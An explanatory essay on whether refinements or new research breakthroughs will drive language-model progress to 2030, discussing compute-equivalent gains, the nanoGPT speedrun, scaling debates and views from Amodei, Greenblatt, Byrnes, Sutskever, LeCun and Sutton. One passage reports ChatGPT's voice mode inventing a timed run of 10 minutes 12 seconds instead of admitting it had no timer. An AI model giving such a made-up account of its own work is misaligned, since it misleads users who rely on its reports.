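# Research breakthroughs and product-level improvements as drivers of AI progress in the late 2020s

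## What separates a research breakthrough from an engineering or product improvement

Large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, improve in two ways. Occasionally, researchers find a new idea that changes what is possible. The rest of the time, developers refine what they already have by cleaning the training data, tuning the training process, connecting the model to tools and cutting the price. Forecasters disagree about how much progress refinement alone will produce by 2030, partly because they use "breakthrough" to mean different things.

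### How developers make and ship a model

A language model is a neural network, a fixed pattern of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. This repeats over trillions of tokens. The cost of pre-training depends mostly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token, so training a network with ten billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Developers can improve pre-training by changing the design of the network, the rule that adjusts the parameters,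 the choice of text, the division of compute between a bigger network and more text, or the code that keeps the chips busy.

After pre-training, a network continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of instructions and good replies, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The scorer can be a second model that imitates human raters or a check on whether code passes its tests. Developers improve post-training with better practice problems, more reliable scorers, and distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Pre-training on text followed by reinforcement learning is today's paradigm, the basic method that the leading developers share. It uses the transformer, a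 network design from 2017.

The finished model only turns text into text. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop for acting. A coding scaffold lets the model open files, run tests, read the error messages and try again, all without changing its parameters. The product is a particular model and scaffold offered through an interface, with a speed, a usage limit and a price. A company can improve the scaffold, interface, speed, usage limit or price without training anything.

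### Three kinds of improvement

A research breakthrough is a new idea that changes how much a given amount of compute or data can achieve, or produces abilities that refining the old method did not. An engineering improvement refines a known method inside the developer's training process, such as through better data, tuning or hardware use. A product-level improvement changes what users receive without needing a new learning method. Examples include tools, memory, a scaffold, a lower price and a routine model update.

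Engineering and product-level improvements differ in who can make them and how much they cost. Only the developer can change the training process, while a start-up can build a scaffold around a model that it rents. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the compute bill for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at around $50 million. It finds that adapting an existing model to use a new technique typically costs less than 1% of the model's original training. Some of these adaptations involve further training. In one of the paper's cases, Toolformer, researchers trained an existing model to call a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, using about 0.1% of its pre-training compute. Toolformer still counts as a product-level improvement because it used an old learning method to produce a model with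 tools.

Most engineering improvements reach users in a routine model update, so a forecaster who counts better training data as one gain and the update that includes it as another has counted the same gain twice. Some engineering gains are also limited. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, points out that work on hardware use can never push a chip past 100% utilisation. Developers must keep doing this work as chips and clusters change, but the gains can't compound year after year.

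### Compute as a common unit

Improvements come in units that don't compare: a few points on a mathematics test, a lower error in predicting text. Davidson and colleagues proposed converting them all into training compute, and named the result the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model with training compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same compute C and the improvement.
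3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a $10 million training run that produces a model able to solve 40% of a set of coding tasks. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can get the same 40% for $5 million, or keep spending $10 million and get what $20 million would have bought before. Amodei says companies nearly always take the second option, because a smarter model is worth more to them than the saving.

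Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods twice as efficient as the baseline counts as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The unit is imprecise, partly because a gain can vary widely by task. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human examples and ratings, has an estimated gain of more than 3,900× at following instructions and none on many other language tasks, so the relevant figure depends on the model's intended use. Distillation causes a different problem. According to the research group Epoch AI, it cuts the compute needed to match an existing larger model, but the same compute does not then take the developer beyond that model. A distilled model can therefore show a huge gain without raising the best available performance.

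### Four tests for a breakthrough

People who call something a breakthrough usually have one of four tests in mind, and they seldom state which.

The simplest test is the size of the gain. Amodei reports that leading companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and occasionally very large ones of about 10×. There is no agreed cut-off for a breakthrough. The test would also count some unlikely techniques as breakthroughs. For example, in Davidson and colleagues' survey, putting a few solved examples into the prompt, which involves no training, gave a gain of more than 26× on one language-understanding benchmark.

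Another test is whether the gain grows with scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) compares a new algorithm with its predecessor at a low and a high level of compute. It classes an advance as compute-independent if the benefit is similar at both levels, and as compute-dependent if the benefit is small or even negative at the low level and large at the high one. Compute-dependent advances are more commonly called scale-dependent innovations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the gain precisely as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C.

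A little algebra shows when f grows. Let the old method's error fall with compute as aC^(−β) and the new method's as a′C^(−β′), the power-law form that researchers commonly fit to training runs. Setting the two errors equal gives

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/β′) × C^(1 − β/β′).

If the exponents are equal, C cancels out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β′ is a quarter larger than β, the gain grows as C^0.2, so every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.5 without any further ideas.

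Some changes do not fit an efficiency scale, so people ask whether they gave models new abilities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts learning from human feedback, long reasoning before an answer, and the handling of several media in this group. It also includes tools, which is a problem for the test because a web browser lets a model answer questions about this morning's news, yet hardly anyone would call the browser a research breakthrough. The test is also harder to apply because many techniques, as Davidson and colleagues note, only start to work once models are large enough. In those cases, the new ability comes from both the idea and the compute.

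The remaining test is whether extrapolating the earlier trend would have failed to predict the advance. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases from a forecasting research group, measures how many years ahead of the trend an advance is. If a quantity was 600 five years ago, had been rising by two a year, and is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The group counts anything above ten years as substantial. By that standard, AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people regard as the start of the deep-learning boom, was not a discontinuity in error rates, although the comparison uses only two earlier years of competition results.

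Ten years of progress is a strange yardstick for language models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, ten years brings fifteen halvings, or a gain of about 33,000×, which no single idea is likely to deliver at once. An idea that halves the compute needed is worth eight months of progress, and one that cuts it tenfold is worth a little over two years. Amodei applies the test on this shorter scale to DeepSeek-V3, a cheap and strong Chinese model from December 2024. He expected training costs to fall about fourfold in a year and allowed another factor of two because the model was somewhat weaker than the best American ones. An eightfold drop in cost would therefore have been normal, and he judged the model "not a unique breakthrough".

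A new method can also speed up progress without causing a sudden jump. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI found such an acceleration on three measures of capability but no sign of it on a fourth, so the choice of measure matters here as well.

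### The tests on three cases

The transformer, a design named mixture-of-experts and an ordinary price cut come out differently on the four tests.

| | Transformer (2017) | Mixture-of-experts | Tenfold price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gain | Large | 2× to over 7× | 10× in price |
| Grows with scale | Yes | Disputed | Does not apply |
| New abilities | Not at first | No | Only indirectly |
| Off the trend | Doubtful | Probably not | No |

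The transformer replaced recurrent networks, which process a text one token after another. Its central operation, self-attention, compares every token with every other. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, but chips can do them in parallel, so large training runs benefit most. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 20 to 50×. The transformer does less well on the other two tests. The 2017 paper reported better machine translation, a task older networks could already do, and the abilities that made the design famous came later, with far larger training runs. Nor does the transformer clearly break the trend. Ho and colleagues fitted a constant rate of improvement to 231 language models, and versions that let the scaling exponents vary did no better on data held back from the fit. However, they fitted that curve afterwards, and a forecaster in 2016 could not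 have drawn it.

Mixture-of-experts is harder to classify. An ordinary "dense" transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeekMoE, for example, has 16 billion parameters, activates 2.8 billion per token, and performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2× gain, based on earlier literature. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at about 7× and classify the design as compute-dependent. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the gain rises with the compute budget, passing 7× at 10²² FLOP for a well-chosen configuration. Their evidence on this point is better because they varied the budget directly, though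 their largest model had only 28 billion parameters. Theory allows for both a constant and a compute-dependent gain. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when adding experts mainly changes the constants of the scaling law and leaves its exponents unchanged.

On the other tests, mixture-of-experts looks like engineering. It does the same things at lower cost, and DeepSeek-V3, which pushed the design further than before, was in line with the existing trend of falling costs, according to Amodei. Its date is also unclear. Sanderson and colleagues trace the research idea to 1991, but large models could use it only after engineers learned to spread the experts across many chips and, by most accounts, to balance the load between them.

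Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost about a tenth as much to use. That tenfold price cut is larger than most estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts, but the two can't be ranked by size alone because price doesn't measure training compute. A company can lower its price through better training, distillation or a thinner profit margin. The price cut is an expected, product-level improvement, though it does make some techniques affordable. For example, having a second model pick the best of 100 attempts gave a gain of more than 26× on a mathematics benchmark, at 200 times the running cost.

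### Why a forecaster needs the distinction

The trend test is the most useful one for forecasting. If extrapolation already captures an idea, the forecast doesn't need to count it separately, however clever it was. But extrapolation can't provide the spread around the trend, which depends heavily on whether progress comes in small steps or large ones.

If efficiency improves threefold a year on average, the improvement could come from six gains of 1.2× each per year or from a single gain of 10× about every 25 months. These two cases call for very different plans. Over four years, the average trend points to about 80×. If gains arrive at random and independently of one another, the small gains have about a three-in-four chance of producing a total between roughly 30× and 200×. With the large gains, there is about a one-in-seven chance that none arrives and a one-in-eight chance that the total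 is 10,000× or more.

A smooth record of algorithmic progress does not show whether it came from many inventions or only a few. Epoch AI explains that a handful of scale-dependent ideas can look like a steady stream of inventions as long as developers keep increasing training compute, because each increase gets more out of the same ideas. Gundlach and colleagues interpret the history this way and describe progress as "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest". If they are right, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow the measured progress in algorithms.

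Major ideas are hard to date because an idea whose benefit grows with scale can look mediocre in a small experiment, and tests large enough to show its value are expensive. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and became important only with models the size of GPT-4 and its successors. Some of the ideas that will matter in 2029 may already have been published with unremarkable results.

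Refinement of today's paradigm may be enough to sustain the recent pace of AI progress from 2027 to 2030, or the pace may depend on ideas that nobody has yet found or tried at scale. Which is true depends on three things. The first is where past gains came from, since a record of many small refinements is safer to extrapolate than a record of two or three lucky ideas. The second is what today's methods lack. One much-discussed candidate is continual learning, the ability to pick up lasting new skills from experience after deployment. If refinement can't supply it, a good trend in efficiency will not help. The third is whether AI systems, as they take over more of the research, will speed up the tuning and data cleaning that make up most refinement or the search for new methods.

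## The case that steady improvement of today's models is enough

People who expect refinements to today's models to sustain AI progress until 2030 think that useful ideas are plentiful and mostly small. Small gains multiply, so a developer that keeps finding them can match the effect of a major breakthrough. This forecast therefore doesn't depend on another breakthrough, although one would help.

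### How small gains multiply

In the January 2025 essay that describes gains of 1.2×, 2× and 10×, Amodei guesses that efficiency now improves by about 4× a year. His team's 2020 estimate was 1.68× a year.

If each gain multiplies efficiency by g, a total improvement of T takes ln T / ln g gains. At 1.2× each, about 13 gains equal a single 10× gain, and about eight a year produce Amodei's 4×. One 2× gain and four 1.2× gains in a year also produce about 4×. The 2020 rate required only about three 1.2× gains a year.

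Eight a year means one every six or seven weeks, which seems a modest target for a large company.

The arithmetic does assume that the gains are independent, and some aren't. Malte Skarupke's *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* (2026) explains that transformers attend heavily to the first token of a text when nothing else in it matters. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have an explicit "sink" to deal with this, and the Qwen team in China gets the same benefit from an extra gate after the attention step, so a developer that adopts both should not expect double the gain.

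### The nanoGPT speedrun

Companies keep most of their efficiency gains secret, so the best public example comes from hobbyists and academics. The nanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. At one point, contestants had cut the time by a factor of 15 with 21 innovations, which averaged a speedup of about 1.14× each (the 21st root of 15). They had changed almost every part of the process, including the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters), the attention mechanism, the precision of the arithmetic and the code. One 9% gain came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library used for training.

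Skarupke reports that by January 2026 the record had fallen to under 2 minutes for a run that took 45 minutes two years earlier, a speedup of more than 22×, and attributes half of it to better optimizers.

Defenders of steady progress use the speedrun to answer the familiar argument that nobody invented the aeroplane by improving carriages. They say continuous progress requires many possible sources of improvement, each small once people have found the easy ones, rather than a smooth path from every technology to its successor.

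A gain of 22× in two years is about 4.7× a year, close to Amodei's guess, but the agreement may be a coincidence. A speedrun experiment takes only a few minutes of computing, so contestants can test far more ideas than a company can test on its largest model. Some tricks that help a small model also do nothing for a big one. The contestants began from a fairly plain starting point, with easy gains still to find. Frontier developers, however, can also change their training data and buy better chips. The speedrun is good evidence that many small gains exist and add up, but weak evidence of how fast frontier companies improve.

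### Many changes to one design

Frontier models seem to have changed in a similar way, judging by similar models that have been published. According to Skarupke, the code of a modern open model still looks much like that of the 2017 transformer, with the same three components stacked many times, but nearly every detail has changed.

Enough small improvements can add up to a new ability, as the growth of context windows shows. A context window is the length of text a model can handle at once. Meta's Llama 3 could take in 8,192 tokens, and its successor, Llama 3.1, could take in 128,000. Most of that increase came from learning how to extend the model's existing method for tracking the position of each word. Other developers added methods for saving memory and for splitting a long text across many chips. Together, these changes let models work through a whole codebase, which coding assistants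 such as Claude Code rely on.

Skarupke used to think that language models needed algorithmic breakthroughs to stop making odd mistakes, but now thinks "we can hill-climb our way out of this". He would still be surprised if there were no big steps as well.

Much of the recent progress has come from work on data, which Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, describes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* (2025). Progress got harder once developers had used nearly all the open text on the web. A company that wants its model to do well in one programming language, or in a specialised area of medicine or finance, may now have to find or generate a lot of text on the subject, remove poor-quality and duplicate material, and paraphrase what remains. Teaching a model to use a web browser takes even more labour, because developers have to build many simulated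 environments for it to practise in. Ng expects this piecemeal work to keep progress rapid even if no breakthrough makes it easier.

He also expects it to take many years, and rejects the idea that language models will reach human-level generality within a few. Amodei is far more optimistic about much the same process because he expects trained skills to spread further. If each environment teaches a model only one skill, developers have an almost endless number to build. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei compared today's reinforcement learning with early pre-training. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of stories, and it generalised poorly to other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages and began to pick up patterns that nobody had taught it, such as a rough version of linear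 regression from a list of house sizes and prices. Reinforcement learning began with mathematics contests and has since moved to code and many other tasks, and Amodei expects this broader training to generalise as GPT-2's did.

### What laboratory leaders said in 2026

In the same interview Amodei went further than the compute multipliers. He still holds a hypothesis that he wrote down in 2017, that clever new methods matter very little. What matters is a short list:

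- the amount of compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that keeps working as training grows
- numerical stability, which takes up the last two of the seven items.

This is compatible with an essay about companies constantly discovering better methods if no particular method is essential, since a company that misses one can find another or spend more on compute.

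Amodei thinks pre-training, reinforcement learning and the ability to learn from a long context may be enough to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He gave this a 90% chance of happening within ten years and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three years. He regards lengthening the context as an engineering problem. A context of a million tokens can already hold text that would take a person days or weeks to read, and he sees nothing to stop developers from training models on longer ones.

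His company has made a similar argument about the field's history. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) counts the transformer and mixture-of-experts among a few "eureka" moments that come years apart. Most of the work in between follows a simple cycle: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". Claude is good at that cycle. In one recurring test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

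By September, Amodei was worried about the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The same month, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, predicted that the current path would probably bring further, equal or larger jumps in capability within a few years. In November, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

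Executives have a commercial reason to say that their current methods will keep working. But Amodei and Pachocki were both calling for caution in September, and Amodei wanted companies to slow down, so salesmanship alone is a less convincing explanation for their forecasts. A better reason for doubt is that both describe past progress as involving more than refinement. Amodei's 2025 essay treats paradigm changes as separate from the multipliers and gives reasoning models as the latest example. Pachocki opens *An Alien Mind* (2026) with the night in mid-2023 when early results convinced his team that reasoning training would scale. Their forecasts may still be right if the latest paradigm change can produce much more progress.

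### Very large tasks with few new ideas

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had expected slower progress, changed his mind in early 2026 after running models on very large projects. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he looks at software tasks that need little invention and whose results are easy to check. He measures performance by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. He estimated that public models in March 2026 had a time horizon on these tasks of somewhere between one month and several years at a 50% success rate, and a much shorter one at 90%.

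He had expected models to have a horizon about 4 times longer on these tasks than on the standard set used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It now looked more like 20 times longer, because models can work in a loop that needs no new learning method. A model writes a set of tests, changes the program, runs the tests and repeats. When it makes a mistake, a test usually fails and the model can try again, so it doesn't need good judgement at every step.

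Greenblatt tried this on two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. After he spent an hour or two writing instructions, the models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them with only occasional nudges. The code was poor, but one of the programs came close to or beat a substantial commercial product in some respects.

He also gave the system an AI research task, which was to improve something that experts had already optimised well. It made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It was bad at finding promising ideas and choosing between them, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments.

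These results support the steady-improvement view if AI progress consists mostly of work that needs few ideas. Greenblatt thinks much of it does, and that very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up considerably. But he doesn't think most research at AI companies is currently the easy-to-check kind that models excel at, because the experiments are expensive or someone has to interpret the results. He roughly doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%.

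### Does the 4× figure count hardware twice?

Steven Byrnes, who expects a different paradigm to overtake language models eventually, doesn't believe Amodei's figure of 4× a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he points out that it implies about a 16,000× improvement over seven years. Byrnes allows for slower progress in the early years and still gets at least 3,000×, far more than he can find in the known improvements to learning algorithms.

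He suspects that part of the total comes from adapting software to new hardware. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their maximum speed. It doubles its number of chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%, a real improvement of 1.5×. The company now has twice as much useful compute as it started with, but a forecaster who multiplies 2× for the chips by 1.5× for the engineering will get 3×.

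Byrnes's other example is a new chip that can do arithmetic with fewer bits per number. Engineers adjust the training process to tolerate the lower precision, and costs fall by a factor of 1.3. The company may call this algorithmic progress, while an outsider who compares chip prices and speeds has already counted it as better hardware.

Some readers of Byrnes's essay replied that Amodei may only have meant the current rate. Byrnes accepts this to a small extent. He also admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows the subject far better.

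Amodei's wording also suggests another answer, that 4× may be a fall in dollar cost that includes cheaper computing. He writes that new generations of hardware have "the same effect" as better methods, and that the older figure of 1.68× left hardware out. He then uses 4× as the yearly fall in the cost of training a model of fixed quality. If this reading is right, a forecaster can multiply 4× by growth in spending, but not by growth in FLOP. Byrnes cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power available per dollar rises by about 30% a year. Dividing 4× by 1.3 leaves about 3.1× for everything else.

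Even this may be high as a long-run average. Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train. The cost fell about 600× in seven years, or 2.5× a year, including hardware improvements. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the comparison would barely capture improvements that grow with scale.

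Byrnes is probably right that people shouldn't treat 4× as a rate of algorithmic progress. His objection weakens any forecast that multiplies 4× by compute growth, but it does less to weaken the idea that small gains accumulate. If the rate were 2.5× a year, developers would need about five gains of 1.2× each year, instead of the eight needed for 4×.

### The ceiling on optimisation

The limit on making code run faster is a more lasting problem. Chip utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and developers can lower numerical precision only so far. They have moved from 32 bits per number to 16, then 8, and in some models 4. A 4-bit format can represent only about fifteen different values, and two more halvings would bring developers to a single bit.

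Byrnes thinks optimisation might speed up a careless early version of a training process by 20×, and might still yield perhaps 3× many months later. Some of the speedrun's progress comes from this kind of optimisation, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate its curve indefinitely.

Defenders of the view can accept all of this. Progress can continue after one source of gains runs out as long as others replace it, and work on data and practice environments has no equally obvious limit. Byrnes himself thinks better data is almost certainly improving the best models, since companies would not otherwise spend billions of dollars a year on it. But extrapolating from past progress then assumes that new sources will appear about as fast as old ones run out, which has happened so far but isn't guaranteed to continue.

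### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over?

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so models might become very good at programming and mathematics while improving slowly at everything else. Amodei is very confident about tasks with checkable results, but has a little doubt about planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He says models already show substantial transfer from tasks that a computer can check to tasks that it can't.

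Greenblatt is less reassuring. He thinks models do better on tasks that are easy to check, both because the developer can train on them and because the model can test its own work as it goes. By his account, performance drops most when the model can't test its own work, even if the developer can still mark the result. He finds that taste and judgement improve considerably more slowly than general skill at carrying out tasks, and that taste learned in one field doesn't transfer well to others.

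Benchmarks over-represent the work that suits current training, because the people who design them prefer answers that a program can mark. This weakens one of the most popular arguments for steady progress, that models keep passing tests that sceptics expected to need a new idea. For example, scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years.

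Anthropic found that Claude's success rate on its engineers' most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That figure relies on another Claude model's judgement of whether each session succeeded, and most of the problems were still technical. The results make a complete failure to generalise unlikely, but they provide little evidence about whether models will learn to choose a good research direction.

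### What would count against the view

A fall in the number of small gains would be the most direct evidence. If companies that once found eight a year found only three, their progress would fall back to near the 2020 rate of 1.68×. Outsiders can't count these gains, but they can watch whether the cost of matching an older model keeps falling at the usual pace on more than one kind of task.

A widening gap between performance on tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are not would weaken the case just as much. Greenblatt estimates that the time horizon on randomly chosen work inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and sees no sign that this gap is growing quickly. If it grew to a factor of 20 while scores on coding tests kept rising, refinement would be improving a narrower set of abilities than its defenders claim.

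Amodei's predictions about learning on the job offer a way to test this view. Patel asked him when an AI video editor would be as good as a person who had spent six months learning a client's tastes, and Amodei guessed one to three years. He also thought there was a good chance that continual learning would be solved within a year or two. If, by early 2029, models trained on far longer contexts still learn less from six months of work than a new employee does, it would be hard to maintain that the problem was only engineering.

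Anthropic says a broader warning sign would be capabilities improving more slowly despite more compute and data. It accepts that scaling might not produce research judgement, in which case progress could require a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. It thinks this is unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off so far.

A breakthrough before 2030 would count against this view if companies without the new method fell behind the earlier trend and could not catch up by refining their existing models. The breakthrough alone would not refute the view, since its defenders expect occasional large gains.

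## The case that new research breakthroughs are still needed

Some researchers who doubt that refinement is enough predict that progress will stall as extra compute and data yield smaller and smaller gains, which would make extrapolated trends fail before 2030. Others expect models to keep improving but still lack some important ability until someone has a new idea. In that case, benchmark scores and revenue could rise for years, and a forecaster who extrapolated them would be wrong mainly about the work that needs that ability.

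Ilya Sutskever has seemed to hold both positions. He co-founded OpenAI, served as its chief scientist and now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion and plans no quick product releases. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that the field was returning to an age of research, like the one from 2012 to 2020, after an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he thinks every company pursued scaling because it worked so reliably, but that pre-training data is finite and bigger clusters no longer guarantee a qualitative leap.

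That sounded like a prediction of a stall, but within days he wrote on X that current methods would keep delivering improvements and wouldn't stall, though "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder treated this as a retreat, but it is fairly consistent with the interview, where he had also told Patel that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what AI can do.

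### Learning from a few examples

Sutskever thinks the missing ability is generalisation, or applying what one has learned to cases that look different. People can do this after very few examples, a skill researchers call sample efficiency. He gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours.

Self-driving cars need far more practice than people do, though the gap is easy to exaggerate. Transformer's news feature *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares the 50 supervised hours Florida requires of learner drivers with the more than 200 million miles Waymo's cars have driven, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's real mileage is over 130,000 times a learner's. But Waymo's total includes trips its cars made after they could already drive, and a teenager has some 16 years of practice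 at seeing and moving. Even if adjusting for both reduced the ratio a thousandfold, the car would still need over a hundred times as much experience as the learner.

Sutskever's example for language models is a coding assistant that fixes one bug, introduces another, and brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspects that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused. Pre-training used all the available text, whereas developers have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and they tend to pick ones that resemble the benchmarks, often without meaning to.

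Sutskever also speculates that human emotions work as a robust value function, built in by evolution, that models lack. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how well things are going before the final result arrives. A programmer often senses after ten minutes that an approach is hopeless, while a model that receives a score only at the end has to finish the attempt to find out. Sutskever won't describe how he would give a machine a similar value function, because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely, so outsiders have no proposed method to assess. He concedes that human neurons may do more computing than people assume, which could be an obstacle.

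A puzzle that spread online in February 2026 shows the sort of failure he means. People asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* describes a test in which 42 of 53 models said to walk, which would leave the car at home. Yubo Li and colleagues later studied six open models and found that the short distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as strongly as the goal of washing the car.

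However, odd mistakes can also come from missing tools. In another viral clip, a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it after a few seconds and was told the run had taken 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. Inventing a time was still a bad error, but adding a timer, a product-level improvement, would make the feature work.

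### Predicting what actions do

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in 2025, saying that scaling language models would not lead to human-level AI. He thinks they lack a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and how an action would change that. A person carrying a full cup of coffee, for example, can foresee that stopping suddenly would spill it. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that can make such predictions and plan with them.

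His design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. On video, training works roughly as follows:

1. The training software hides part of a clip.
2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the visible part into a list of numbers.
3. Another encoder turns the hidden part into its own list.
4. A predictor network estimates the hidden part's list from the visible part's list.
5. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the estimate and the real list.

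JEPA is trained to reduce the distance between P(E(x)) and E′(y), where x is the visible part, y is the hidden part, E and E′ are the encoders, and P is the predictor. The predictor never has to reproduce the pixels. In a video of a tree in the wind, nobody can predict where each leaf will be, so a model trained to predict every pixel wastes computation on the leaves. JEPA can leave out the position of each leaf and still represent that the tree is swaying. Encoders that output the same numbers for every clip would make the error zero, so designers need a safeguard, such as making one encoder a slowly updated copy of the other.

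A robot can use the same approach if the predictor also takes an action as input. The software runs many candidate actions through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Using V-JEPA 2, Meta's version for video, a robot followed commands to move particular objects it had not seen before. The news site Transformer points out that this kind of planning has so far worked only for fairly short and specific tasks. LeCun's supporters hope it will extend to abstract goals such as entering a new market.

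Models that predict pixels have also learned more about the physical world than LeCun's argument might suggest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a test of Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3 on more than 18,000 videos. Veo 3 could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without training on either task. Google DeepMind also announced plans for large world models in early 2025. If LeCun is right about the gap, the companies he criticises may still fill it.

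### Learning after release

Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, objects that language models stop learning when their developers release them. A model can read new information in its context window, but this doesn't change its weights, the parameters that store what it learned in training. Patel makes a similar point about office work with his example of the video editor, whose value comes mostly from learning a client's tastes on the job. One commenter in an online debate about AI progress compared language models to a genius with severe amnesia and little ability to stay on task, who would be almost useless in most jobs. The commenter still expected human-level AI fairly soon, on the grounds that language models are already good enough and developers could add the missing parts.

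In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says he wants AI research to start again. He and Javed, his former student, base their argument on what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton also calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because the program that generates it can represent only a small, simplified world.

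Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. A company would need experts who understood the problem to generate practice data for it, but not if the drone learned from its own flights. The hosts objected that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed replied by asking how many engineers it took to build the simulator and to correct it each time it differed from the road. His argument directly challenges the plan to build ever more practice environments, which many supporters of steady improvement rely on. But it is about cost and coverage, so it doesn't show that the plan will fail for valuable jobs where a company can afford the engineers.

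The technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a network already knows. In its simplest form, training changes each weight w by the rule

w ← w − αg,

where g measures how the error changes with that weight and α, the step size, is the same for every weight. An update from one new example can therefore disturb weights that hold older knowledge. Sutton would give each weight its own step size and have the network learn these as well. Most would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that need to change.

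Sutton would also keep adding new units with random weights. Networks begin with random weights, and he says training gradually uses up the variety they provide. His group published a paper in *Nature* on continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps replenishing that variety. He calls forgetting "totally curable" and hopes to have much better continual learning within a couple of years.

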